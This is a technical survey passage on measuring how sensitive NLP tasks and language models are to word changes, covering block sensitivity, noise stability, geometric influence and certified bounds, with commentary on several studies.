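The "painfully funny" review has three separate sensitive groups and a block sensitivity of 1.88. Changing "funny" to "bleak" makes it negative, and so does changing "behavior" to "movies". Redrawing the words around "funny" can produce "Not a funny story, just bad behavior". The review mixes praise with negative words, as sensitive reviews typically do. Across 445 reviews, sensitivity was higher in those where people had labelled some phrases positive and others negative.

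### A bound for classifiers that average

Many older text classifiers compute a feature vector for each short run of words and average these vectors. Their scores have the form

$$f(x) = h\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_i(x_i, \dots, x_{i+k-1})\Big),$$

where each feature vector $g_i$ depends on $k$ neighbouring words and has length at most $C$. The function $h$ magnifies any change by at most its Lipschitz constant $L$. With $k = 1$ this covers averages of word vectors, and with larger $k$ it covers convolutional networks with average pooling. Proposition 1 of Hahn and colleagues states that, at any text length,

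$$bs(f,x) \le 2L^2C^2k^2 .$$

To prove it, fix a way of splitting the text and redraw the words in one group $P$. Each word appears in at most $k$ of the feature vectors, so at most $k|P|$ vectors change, each by at most $2C$. The average therefore moves by at most $2Ck|P|/n$, and the score by at most $L$ times that. A variance is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws, so

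$$s(f,x,P) \le \frac12\left(\frac{2LCk|P|}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{2L^2C^2k^2|P|^2}{n^2}.$$

Now add over the groups. Their sizes sum to $n$, so their squared sizes sum to at most $n^2$, which cancels the denominator. (A variance is also at most a quarter of the squared range, and using this fact instead removes the factor 2.)

The sum of squares reaches $n^2$ only when one group contains the whole text. If every group is a single word, the same calculation gives $2L^2C^2k^2/n$, which shrinks as the text gets longer, just as the total influence of MEAN does.

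The proposition limits the score but not the label obtained by thresholding it. For example, MAJORITY thresholds an average of single tokens, yet its sensitivity at nearly balanced strings is $(n+1)/2$. The bound also depends on the constants. With $L = 1$ and single words, it is 2 for vectors of length 1 but 50 for vectors of length 5. The proposition therefore gives a reason to expect such classifiers to struggle on sensitive tasks, but it doesn't show how sensitive a task must be before they should fail.

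### The study of 15 tasks

Measuring sensitivity on a real task requires a way to redraw texts and the correct labels for the redrawn texts. For most tasks, Hahn and colleagues obtained the labels from RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer that they fine-tuned on each task. They redrew the texts with XLNet and u-PMLM, language models that can fill in words in any order. They took ten draws per group, for at least 150 texts in most tasks.

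A text of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible groups of tokens, so they considered only runs of up to eight neighbouring tokens and combinations of segments from the text divided into seven equal parts. This gives at most $8n + 256$ groups, or 496 for a 30-token text instead of about a billion. On 20 short reviews, the restriction lowered the average block sensitivity from 1.59 to 1.35, but the values with and without it had a correlation of 0.95. The true drop may be smaller, because each group's variance was estimated from only ten draws, and a search over more groups finds more whose estimate is high by chance.

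The study covered four text classification tasks, the nine tasks of the GLUE benchmark, two tests of grammar and some parsing decisions. (Hahn and colleagues count 15 tasks, although the list has 18 entries if each parsing decision counts separately.) For text classification, such as judging the sentiment of film or product reviews, most block sensitivities were below 3. The highest averages came from three GLUE tasks:

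- RTE, deciding whether one passage implies another sentence
- MRPC, deciding whether two sentences mean the same
- WSC, deciding what a pronoun refers to

An RTE example shows how high sensitivity arises. The premise describes Steve Jobs resigning from Apple after an attack by its executives, and the hypothesis is "Steve Jobs worked for Apple". For the premise to imply the hypothesis, the person and the company must match in both texts, and the hypothesis must not go beyond the premise. The models found five separate groups of words where a change could break the implication, such as replacing "Apple" with "Google" in the hypothesis.

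Text length may explain part of the difference between tasks, since longer texts can contain more groups of tokens. In text classification, sensitivity increased with length only for very short sentences, but in GLUE it kept increasing as texts got longer.

Hahn and colleagues then compared each task's average sensitivity with the performance of three classifiers. They measured performance by error reduction, the share of mistakes a classifier avoids compared with always guessing the most common label. The bag-of-embeddings model averages word vectors, and the BiLSTM is an LSTM that processes the text in both directions and was not pretrained. The table shows the correlations between sensitivity and error reduction.

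| Classifier | Redrawing with XLNet | Redrawing with u-PMLM |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of embeddings | −0.71 | −0.66 |
| BiLSTM | −0.82 | −0.76 |
| RoBERTa | −0.05 | −0.07 |

The simple classifiers did worse on sensitive tasks, while RoBERTa's performance was unrelated to sensitivity. A correlation across so few tasks can't separate sensitivity from other differences, such as the amount of training data. Comparing inputs within one task avoids that problem. In SST-2, the simple classifiers made more mistakes on the more sensitive reviews, and sentence length did not explain this.

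RoBERTa also made more mistakes on sensitive reviews, although it did better on them than the simple classifiers did. This result is harder to interpret because the sensitivity estimates use RoBERTa's own labels. When RoBERTa has low confidence in its label for a review, that label is more likely to be wrong and also more likely to change when the words do.

Hahn and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model sensitive operations useful for many tasks, so a simple classifier on top is enough. This is consistent with the limits on transformers, because even an RTE example with five sensitive groups is far less sensitive than PARITY at the same length.

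### Checking the task against human labels

The method relies on RoBERTa to label the redrawn sentences. If those labels are wrong or erratic, a high sensitivity value may be due to RoBERTa rather than the task. Ordinary datasets can't resolve this because they rarely contain two texts that differ in only a few words. *Competency Problems* (2021) points out that sampled data therefore leave a task's sensitivity undetermined.

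Hahn and colleagues tested the objection by having people label the redrawn texts. For 60 SST-2 reviews and 30 RTE pairs, they took the groups that had given the maximum and six redrawn versions for each group. Two or three people labelled each version and could also choose "makes no sense". The labellers chose this for 12% of the RTE versions, and for 11% or 18% of the SST-2 versions, depending on whether XLNet had first been trained on reviews.

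With the better SST-2 samples, RoBERTa agreed with the most common human label 85% of the time, compared with 92% for a single annotator. On RTE the figures were 72% and 79%. Sensitivities computed from human labels correlated strongly with those from RoBERTa, at 0.85 for SST-2 and 0.91 for RTE. The human values for RTE were lower than RoBERTa's, which is partly expected because the experiment used the groups on which RoBERTa's labels had varied most. RTE was still clearly more sensitive than SST-2.

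In this experiment, models still chose the groups and the replacements. In a second experiment, thirty people made both choices instead. They rewrote sentences to reverse the label, then tried to do it again by changing different words, with a bonus for each additional success. In RTE they could change only the premise. According to the fitted regression, they found about 48% more separate changes in RTE than in SST-2, but each additional unit of estimated sensitivity was associated with only about 6% more changes. The experiment therefore supports the estimated difference in sensitivity between the two tasks more strongly than the estimates for individual texts.

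The measurement depends on having a good model, as replacing RoBERTa with the BiLSTM shows. On SST-2, the two models' sensitivities correlated at 0.36 where the BiLSTM's label was correct, but showed no significant correlation where it was wrong. On RTE, where the BiLSTM does no better than chance, its sensitivity was about 0.5 for every input. A weak model can thus make a sensitive task look insensitive. The human labels answer the objection better, but they cover only two of the tasks.

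### Prompts and current language models

The 2021 results remain good evidence about simple classifiers, but they don't explain which tasks are hard for current language models. Even RoBERTa's performance was unrelated to a task's sensitivity. Later studies have mostly used related measures, usually simpler than block sensitivity, to study the models themselves.

In *SMAB*, Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues (2025) replace one word at a time and record whether the label flips. They say that the 2021 method takes exponential time, which is true of the full definition but not of the restricted search. In tweets about airlines, their sensitivity estimates were low for names (0.04 for "Newark") and high for judgements (0.62 for "exceptional"), though one username scored 0.93. They also found that the classifier tended to be less accurate in languages whose distribution of word sensitivities differed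 more from that of English. The correlation was −0.75 for hate speech and −0.91 for inference, though the inference figure is based on only five languages.

*How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023) applies the 2021 method of redrawing words to prompted models. It measures sensitivity as the share of answers, across the original text and its variants, that differ from the model's most common answer. In tests of GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2, Flan-T5 and GPT-JT with various prompts, sensitivity and accuracy were negatively correlated, at −0.88 when the models sampled their answers at random and −0.55 when they always gave the most likely one. Random sampling can change an answer even if the input stays the same, so the stronger correlation partly reflects the models' uncertainty.

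Low sensitivity is not always good, however, because the redrawn text may have a different correct label. When Lu and colleagues put the answer in the prompt, GPT-JT's sensitivity fell to between 0% and 3%, since it could answer without using the text. With an ordinary instruction, its sensitivity was 31% on RTE and 28% on SST-2, although RTE is much more sensitive than SST-2 when measured with human labels. GPT-JT was right on only 58% of RTE examples, so this looks like the same problem as with the BiLSTM, where a model that can't do a task can't be used to measure how sensitive the task is.

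Much of the recent work on "prompt sensitivity" concerns changes that should not affect the answer. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) measures the largest drop in the log-probability of the correct answer across equivalent versions of a problem. This drop is zero for an ideal solver, whereas a perfect sentiment classifier must have the same block sensitivity as the task. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), reformatting the numbers in problems changed 63% of the answers of Mistral-7B, a small model. Accuracy can hide such changes. One kind of edit in *perturber* (2026) changed about fifty answers for each model, but accuracy stayed almost the same because some wrong answers became right.

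Someone has to label both the original and the edited input to separate a model's instability from a real change in the correct answer. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) does this for medical triage, where clinicians judged both versions of each case. On cases where their majority verdict stayed the same, rewriting the text in an uncertain tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on one question from 96.0% to 86.6%. This drop is the model's error. Hahn and colleagues instead used human labels to find changes that a correct model should follow.

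Models can also fail to react when the answer should change. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, changed pivotal words in 50 programming problems, such as "max" to "min", and ran the models' programs on the original problems' tests. About 46% still passed, so at most 54% had followed the new instruction, and some of those may have just contained bugs. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably recognised the problems. About 85% of programs passed even with most of the problem description removed, when the function name was intact.

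Researchers have also applied resampling to the written reasoning of language models, replacing sentences instead of words. *Thought Branches* (2025) regenerates the reasoning from a chosen sentence onwards and measures how much the distribution of final answers shifts. Unlike in the 2021 method, everything after that sentence can change too. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that the earlier reasoning often constrains a sentence so strongly that the new version means nearly the same, just as "witty, seductive" rules out a negative word in place of "gorgeous". It therefore counts only new versions that differ in meaning. This measures the effect of the model writing something different, even where it rarely would, whereas subset sensitivity gives such unlikely alternatives little weight.

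## Token influence and noise stability in language models

Resampling requires a model that can supply plausible replacements. Derivatives avoid this, because each token inside a network is a vector of real numbers, and we can calculate how fast the output changes when one of these numbers moves slightly. The geometric influence of an input $x_i$ on a smooth function $f$ is the average size of this derivative:

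$$I_i^{\mathcal G}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\right| .$$

Keller, Mossel and Sen (2009), in *Geometric Influences*, introduced the measure for yes-or-no functions of real numbers. Such a function is flat except where the answer changes, and it has no derivative there. They therefore fix all inputs but one and take the probability density at the points where the answer changes as that input varies. If the answer is yes whenever $x_1 > 0$, and $x_1$ is a standard Gaussian number, the influence of $x_1$ is the density at zero, about 0.40. For a smooth score that rises from 0 to 1 around zero, the influence approaches the same value as the rise gets steeper.

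Keller and colleagues proved a counterpart of KKL for independent Gaussian inputs. If the answer is yes with probability $t$, some input has a geometric influence of at least $c\,t(1-t)\sqrt{\log n}/n$. Their counterpart of Friedgut's theorem covers only monotone functions.

For bits, the half-difference $(f(x) - f(x^{\oplus i}))/2$ corresponds to the derivative, up to sign. Geometric influence therefore corresponds to the average absolute change $A_i$ in Talagrand's inequality rather than to $\mathrm{Inf}_i$, which averages squares. Geometric influence also depends on the scale of the inputs. If two models compute the same function except that the first model's embeddings are ten times longer, the first model's derivatives are ten times smaller. It is therefore safer to compare the influence of tokens within a model than across models.

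### Influence by position in three language models

Haris and colleagues measured geometric influence in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B on 256-token inputs, using the gradient of the output with respect to the token embeddings. In all three models, a few positions had far more influence than the rest, especially the first and last. No token had zero influence, as expected, because softmax gives every token some weight. Gemma also had one very influential middle layer, and deep models often had layers with hardly any effect on the output.

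They argue that total influence fails to explain this concentration. By their calculation, Friedgut's theorem allows up to 1,024 tokens that each hold at least a tenth of the total influence, whereas their plots show only 5 to 10. But no function can have more than ten such tokens, because eleven would together hold more than the total. If every token has some influence, as they found, the limit is nine. The count was therefore certain to be far below 1,024, so it is no evidence against total influence. The theorem also bounds a different quantity, the number of tokens that is enough to approximate a two-valued function.

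The uneven distribution of influence is better evidence. If all 256 tokens had equal influence, each would have 0.4% of the total and none would reach a tenth. Five tokens with a tenth each have half the total, which leaves an average of 0.2% for each of the other 251. Suppose the output were a weighted sum of independent inputs with equal variance, and the other 251 tokens shared their half equally. The top five would then account for 98% of the output's variance, because variance depends on the squares of the weights. Such a function is close to a junta, but a nonlinear function with the same influences may not be.

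Averaging by position can also hide how concentrated influence is in a few tokens. If the answer always depends on one word that can be anywhere, as in the banned-word filter, the average influence is the same at every position. The measurements therefore show that average influence is different at the ends of the input, but not how few tokens matter in a typical text. The last token may stand out in GPT-2 and Gemma because these models predict the next token from the last position, and residual connections carry that position's own token directly to the output.

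### Changing many tokens at once

Haris and colleagues propose noise stability as a better measure of simplicity. Take a random string $x$ and make a noisy copy $y$, keeping each token with probability $\rho$ and otherwise drawing a new one at random. Each bit then flips with probability $(1-\rho)/2$. Noise stability is the average product of the two outputs:

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}[f(x)f(y)] = \sum_S \rho^{|S|}\hat f(S)^2 .$$

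O'Donnell (2012), in the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, derives the Fourier formula from the fact that, on average, noise multiplies the product $\chi_S$ by $\rho$ for each token in $S$. If $f$ outputs only −1 or +1, noise changes its output with probability $(1 - \mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f))/2$.

Differentiating the formula and setting $\rho = 1$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\rho}\,\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)\Big|_{\rho=1} = \sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2 = I(f).$$

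Total influence is thus the rate at which stability falls when the noise is very slight, which makes sense because such noise rarely flips more than one token. The table shows stability under more noise, for 101 tokens and $\rho = 0.9$. The last column gives the straight-line prediction with slope $I(f)$.

| Function | Noise stability | Probability that the output changes | Straight-line prediction |
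|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 0.00002 | 50% | −9.1 |
| MAJORITY | 0.72 | 14% | 0.20 |
| FIRST | 0.90 | 5% | 0.90 |

About five tokens flip on average. Each flip reverses PARITY's output, but many flips cancel out for MAJORITY. As the input gets longer, MAJORITY's stability approaches $1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\rho$, which is about 0.71 at $\rho = 0.9$, even though its total influence grows without limit.

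For real-valued inputs, Haris and colleagues use a vector $X$ of independent standard Gaussian numbers and the noisy copy

$$Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z ,$$

where $Z$ is a fresh vector of the same kind. Each entry of $Y$ is again a standard Gaussian, and its correlation with the matching entry of $X$ is $\rho$. Hermite polynomials replace the products $\chi_S$. For a single input they begin with $1$, $x$ and $(x^2-1)/\sqrt2$, and for several inputs we multiply them together. If $\tilde f(\alpha)$ is the coefficient of the polynomial with degree $\alpha_i$ in input $i$, and $|\alpha|$ is the sum of these degrees, then

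$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f) = \sum_\alpha \rho^{|\alpha|}\tilde f(\alpha)^2 .$$

The slope at $\rho = 1$ is now $\sum_i \mathbb{E}[(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2]$. Geometric influence averages the absolute value of each derivative instead of its square, so the slope can be large even when geometric influence is small. For the score that climbs from 0 to 1, geometric influence stays near 0.40 as the climb gets steeper, while the average squared derivative grows without limit.

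Influence and noise stability are still related. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm showed that if the squared influences of a two-valued function on bits add up to nearly zero, any fixed amount of noise makes its outputs on the original and noisy inputs almost independent. In *Geometric Influences II*, Keller, Mossel and Sen (2012) proved a Gaussian counterpart using geometric influences.

### A bound on the high-degree part

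High noise stability limits the Fourier weight at high degrees. Let $W$ be the weight at degree $T$ and above. In the formula for stability, each term below degree $T$ keeps at most its full weight, and each of the others keeps at most a fraction $\rho^T$. So

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f) \le \mathbb{E}[f^2] - (1-\rho^T)\,W .$$

If the stability is at least $(1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, rearranging gives

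$$\frac{W}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]} \le \frac{\delta}{1-\rho^T} .$$

The right side is at most $\varepsilon$, for $\varepsilon > \delta$, when

$$T \ge \log_{1/\rho}\frac{1}{1-\delta/\varepsilon} .$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, for example, at most 5% of the weight is at degree 3 and above. Haris and colleagues print this condition in their main text as $T \ge \log_{1/\rho}(1-\delta/\varepsilon)$, which has the wrong sign. The right side is negative, so the condition would hold even for $T = 0$, which would mean that the function's entire weight is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of itself. Their appendix has the correct form.

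The total influence bound, $W \le I(f)/T$, is the limit of the noise stability bound as $\rho$ approaches 1. In that limit, $\delta\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ behaves like $(1-\rho)I(f)$ and $1-\rho^T$ like $(1-\rho)T$, so their ratio tends to $I(f)/T$. With a good choice of $\rho$, noise stability can therefore always match the older bound and often improves on it. For MAJORITY on 101 tokens, total influence limits the weight at degree 15 and above to 54%, and noise stability at $\rho = 0.9$ limits it to 35%, while the true weight is 13%. But a fixed $\rho$ can also give a worse bound, as it does for FIRST, where total influence gives 7% and noise stability at $\rho = 0.9$ gives 13%.

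Haris and colleagues calculated both bounds for four language models, again for degree 15 and above with 256 tokens.

| Model | Bound from total influence | Bound from noise stability |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Gemma | 0.043 | 0.0157 |
| GPT-2 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The caption labels these figures as percentages, though they may be fractions of 1. Either way, noise stability gives the tighter bound, by a factor of 2 for BERT and more than 9 for RoBERTa.

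The small values are weaker evidence about the models than they seem, because they are shares of the output's mean square. This includes the output's constant part, which noise doesn't affect, so a model whose output hardly varies gets an excellent score. Neither method can give a bound below $1/T$ of the variance, or about 7% for $T = 15$, because every non-constant term loses at least a fraction $1-\rho$ of its weight to the noise. A bound of 0.0005 is possible only if the variance is at most 0.75% of the mean square, so GPT-2's output, as measured here, must have been almost constant.

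Nor does a low degree explain why a few tokens dominate. MEAN has only terms of degree 1, and it loses the same share of its variance to noise as FIRST does, yet it depends equally on every token. A stronger conclusion is possible for balanced decisions. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved the "Majority Is Stablest" conjecture, which concerns functions with mean zero and outputs between −1 and +1. If every influence is small enough, the noise stability is at most

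$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho + \varepsilon ,$$

where the first term is the limit for MAJORITY. At $\rho = 0.9$ this limit is 0.71. A balanced classifier with a stability of 0.8 must therefore have at least one token whose influence exceeds some fixed value, however long the input. This still doesn't make the classifier a junta.

### Does total influence extend beyond bits?

Haris and colleagues also object that total influence has no natural extension to real-valued domains and that estimating it by sampling is impractical for larger alphabets. The resampling definition addresses the first objection, since Mossel and colleagues state it for any real-valued function of independent inputs, whether bits, words or Gaussian numbers. *Gaussian Bounds for Noise Correlation of Functions* also uses this definition.

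Mossel and colleagues also define noise stability in this setting, by keeping each input with probability $\rho$ and redrawing it otherwise. Its slope at $\rho = 1$ is again the total influence.

For Gaussian inputs, the results depend on the kind of noise. Redrawing an input weights each term by the number of inputs it contains, while the gradual noise of Haris and colleagues weights each term by its degree. The function $(x^2-1)/\sqrt2$ has one input and degree 2, so its total influence is 1 under redrawing, but its slope under gradual noise is 2. Gradual noise is useful if small movements of an embedding matter, while redrawing is closer to replacing a word.

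The second objection is partly right. The number of samples needed to estimate one token's influence doesn't depend on vocabulary size, but estimating total influence multiplies the sampling error by the input length $n$. Estimating noise stability avoids that factor. For outputs between −1 and +1, about 73,800 pairs of strings are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, at any input length.

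Both measures assume that tokens are independent. At $\rho = 0.9$, about one token in ten is replaced at random, which turns most sentences into nonsense.

### Noise passing through a layer

Haris and colleagues worked out how single layers respond to correlated Gaussian inputs. ReLU, a common nonlinearity in MLPs, replaces negative numbers with zero. Its noise stability is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(X)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Y)] = \frac{1}{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)\Big).$$

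The derivative of the right side is $(\pi-\arccos\rho)/(2\pi)$, which equals 1/2 at $\rho = 1$. This value is the average squared derivative of ReLU, whose slope is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the other half.

To model a deep network, they feed the result back into the formula as the next layer's correlation. The value settles near $2/(3\pi)$, or 0.21, and they conclude that ReLU layers weakly dampen stability. But the formula gives an average product, not a correlation, so the dampening comes from the outputs getting smaller. For two identical inputs it gives 1/2, although the outputs are identical too. Dividing by 1/2 corrects for the change of scale and reverses the conclusion. A correlation of 0.5 then becomes 0.61, and further layers bring it closer to 1. A wide network behaves this way if its random weights have mean zero and preserve the scale of the signal.

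The analysis of attention keeps the number of tokens fixed and lets the width $d$ of their vectors grow, with entries that are independent standard Gaussians. If the score of two tokens is the inner product of their vectors, a token has a score of about $d$ with itself and of order $\sqrt d$ with the others, so nearly all its attention goes to itself. The layer becomes linear, and its stability is $\rho$ times the value without noise. A random low-rank score matrix has the same effect.

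If the score matrix is fully random instead, each position attends to one arbitrary token, and noise can change which one. Stability is then $\rho\,s(\rho)$ times the value without noise, where $s(\rho)$ is the probability that the position still attends to the same token. With two tokens and $\rho = 0.9$, $s(\rho)$ is 0.80 and the product is 0.72.

In these limits, soft attention becomes hard attention. The results therefore do not cover dilution in long texts, where the scores stay bounded as the number of tokens grows, which is the case the $1/n$ bound describes. Haris and colleagues also derive upper and lower bounds that can be carried through several layers, but for an attention layer the gap between them contains a factor exponential in $d^2$.

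### Training for stability

Noise stability can also be part of the training objective. For each training input $X$, Haris and colleagues make a noisy copy $Y$, run the network on both, and subtract a reward for agreement from the usual loss $\ell$:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{reg}} = \ell - \gamma \sum_{c} M(X)_c\,M(Y)_c .$$

Here $M(X)_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the regulariser. The regulariser adds one forward pass per step. The training recipe keeps each token with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and otherwise replaces it with a uniformly random token, which may be the same one. The true correlation is therefore $(1+\rho)/2$, so setting $\rho$ to 0.05 or 0.25 gives true correlations of 0.525 and 0.625.

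They tested the regulariser on tasks with grokking, where a network suddenly starts to generalise after a long period without progress. A two-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113 needed about 3,300 iterations with the regulariser, instead of 4,500. This is a saving of 27%, which they report as a 36% acceleration because 4,500 is 1.36 times 3,300. They also report a speed-up of about 35% on computing the parity of two or three hidden tokens when some labels are wrong.

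Regularisation had its largest effect on next-token prediction for Wikipedia text, where it cut the iterations needed to reach 70% accuracy from 4,000 to 1,000. The reported 75% is the reduction in iterations, which would be an acceleration of 300% if calculated the same way as for the addition task. The network had four layers of width 30 and a vocabulary of 500 tokens, and it trained on 1,000 examples of 20 tokens each, so the result may not carry over to language models of practical size.

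The speed-up on parity is surprising because the correct function is unstable. The parity of $k$ tokens has stability $\rho^k$, so the regulariser discourages the network from learning it. One possible explanation is that the reward also favours confident predictions, since it is largest when the network gives probability 1 to the same class for both inputs. Comparing runs with and without the regulariser can't separate this effect from that of stability. Haris and colleagues used the same random seed for both, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how much training time varies between seeds.

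Without the regulariser, noise stability on the parity task started high and fell towards the value for the correct function, and it began falling well before the error on new examples dropped. In the modular addition run of Vasudeva and colleagues, sensitivity also changed long before accuracy did, but the network became less sensitive rather than more.

### Proving that a model ignores some tokens

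Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, look for proofs that a given trained model ignores part of its input, which averages cannot provide. They fix a string at the start of the input and a single token at the end, and let the tokens in between vary. The string "overwhelms" the model if the top-ranked next token is the same for every choice of those tokens.

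The proof compares two numbers. One is an upper bound $D$ on how much any logit (the score for a possible next token) can differ between two choices of the free tokens. The other is the gap $G$ between the two highest logits, measured on a single example. If

$$D < \frac{G}{2},$$

the top-ranked token can never change. Suppose the highest logits are 7 and 5 and $D$ is 0.9. The first can fall to 6.1 at most and the second can rise only to 5.9, so the order stays the same.

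To calculate $D$, the algorithm first bounds the normalisation factors and attention scores over all choices of the free tokens, then uses these bounds to derive the largest share of attention the free tokens can receive. With 501 fixed and 25 free tokens, the share is 4.8% if all scores are equal, but it could reach 27% if every free token's score might be 2 higher than the fixed tokens' scores. The algorithm then bounds the resulting change in the head's output and uses Lipschitz constants to bound its effect through the rest of the network. The $1/n$ bound relies on the same dilution, but this calculation uses the actual weights instead of an unspecified constant.

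Stambler and colleagues tested a version in which the free tokens can appear in any order but their identities are known. Reordering doesn't affect normalisation in their model, which makes the bounds much tighter. They trained a one-layer model of width 512, with no masking of later positions, on news articles. The free tokens came from a sentence of *Hamlet* or one of *The Old Man and the Sea*. The fixed strings, up to 500 tokens long, were news sentences, random tokens or repetitions of "what is it".

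For some of the longer fixed strings, the algorithm proved that the order of the free tokens did not affect the prediction. The *Hamlet* passage has more than $10^{21}$ possible orders, too many to test one by one. The bound on the logits changed little until the input reached about 180 tokens, then dropped sharply, and did so again near 350 tokens.

They also let the model continue writing and added each new token to the fixed part. With the *Hamlet* passage and a repeated or random fixed string, the proof continued to hold. With the other passage and news sentences, it failed after a few tokens. A failed proof is inconclusive because the bound may be too loose.

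These results cover changes in the order of known tokens, but not arbitrary replacements. They assume the model always picks the top-ranked token. The logits can still change, so a model that samples its answers may respond to the free tokens. The method extends to deeper networks in principle, but Stambler and colleagues say the bounds become too loose to be useful.

### Deletion and gradients

To find out why a model gave a particular answer, people usually delete or mask tokens in that text, or compute the gradient of the output there. These methods avoid averaging over other texts, but they too can miss some of the ways the output depends on a token.

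| Method | What it changes | What it averages over | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | one token | all inputs | effects confined to rare inputs |
| Geometric influence | one token's vector, very slightly | all inputs | effects of replacing a token where the output is locally flat |
| Noise stability | many tokens at once | all inputs and all noise | which tokens are responsible |
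| Deletion | one token in one text | nothing | tokens that can stand in for each other |
| Gradient attribution | one token's vector in one text, very slightly | nothing | effects of replacing a token where the output is locally flat |
| Certified bound | all free tokens | nothing, since it covers the worst case | independence that the bound is too loose to prove |

Suppose a review contains two enthusiastic words, and either one is enough for a positive verdict. Deleting just one doesn't change the verdict, so neither appears to matter. But across all four ways of masking these words, each word determines the verdict when the other is masked. This happens in half the cases, so each word has an influence of 1/2. Influence computed on masked versions of a text therefore averages the effect of deleting a word over every combination of other deletions.

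Gradients understate a token's influence when the output has levelled off. For example, if the score is $\tanh(5x)$ and the token $x$ is either −1 or +1, flipping the token moves the score from almost −1 to almost +1. Its influence is therefore nearly 1, but the derivative at both values is only 0.0009. Averaging the derivative over texts still gives 0.0009, because the token never takes any other value. Averaging over Gaussian inputs gives a geometric influence of 0.79, since many of them fall on the steep part of the curve. The measurements on GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma take gradients at the embeddings of actual tokens, so they can understate influence in the same way.
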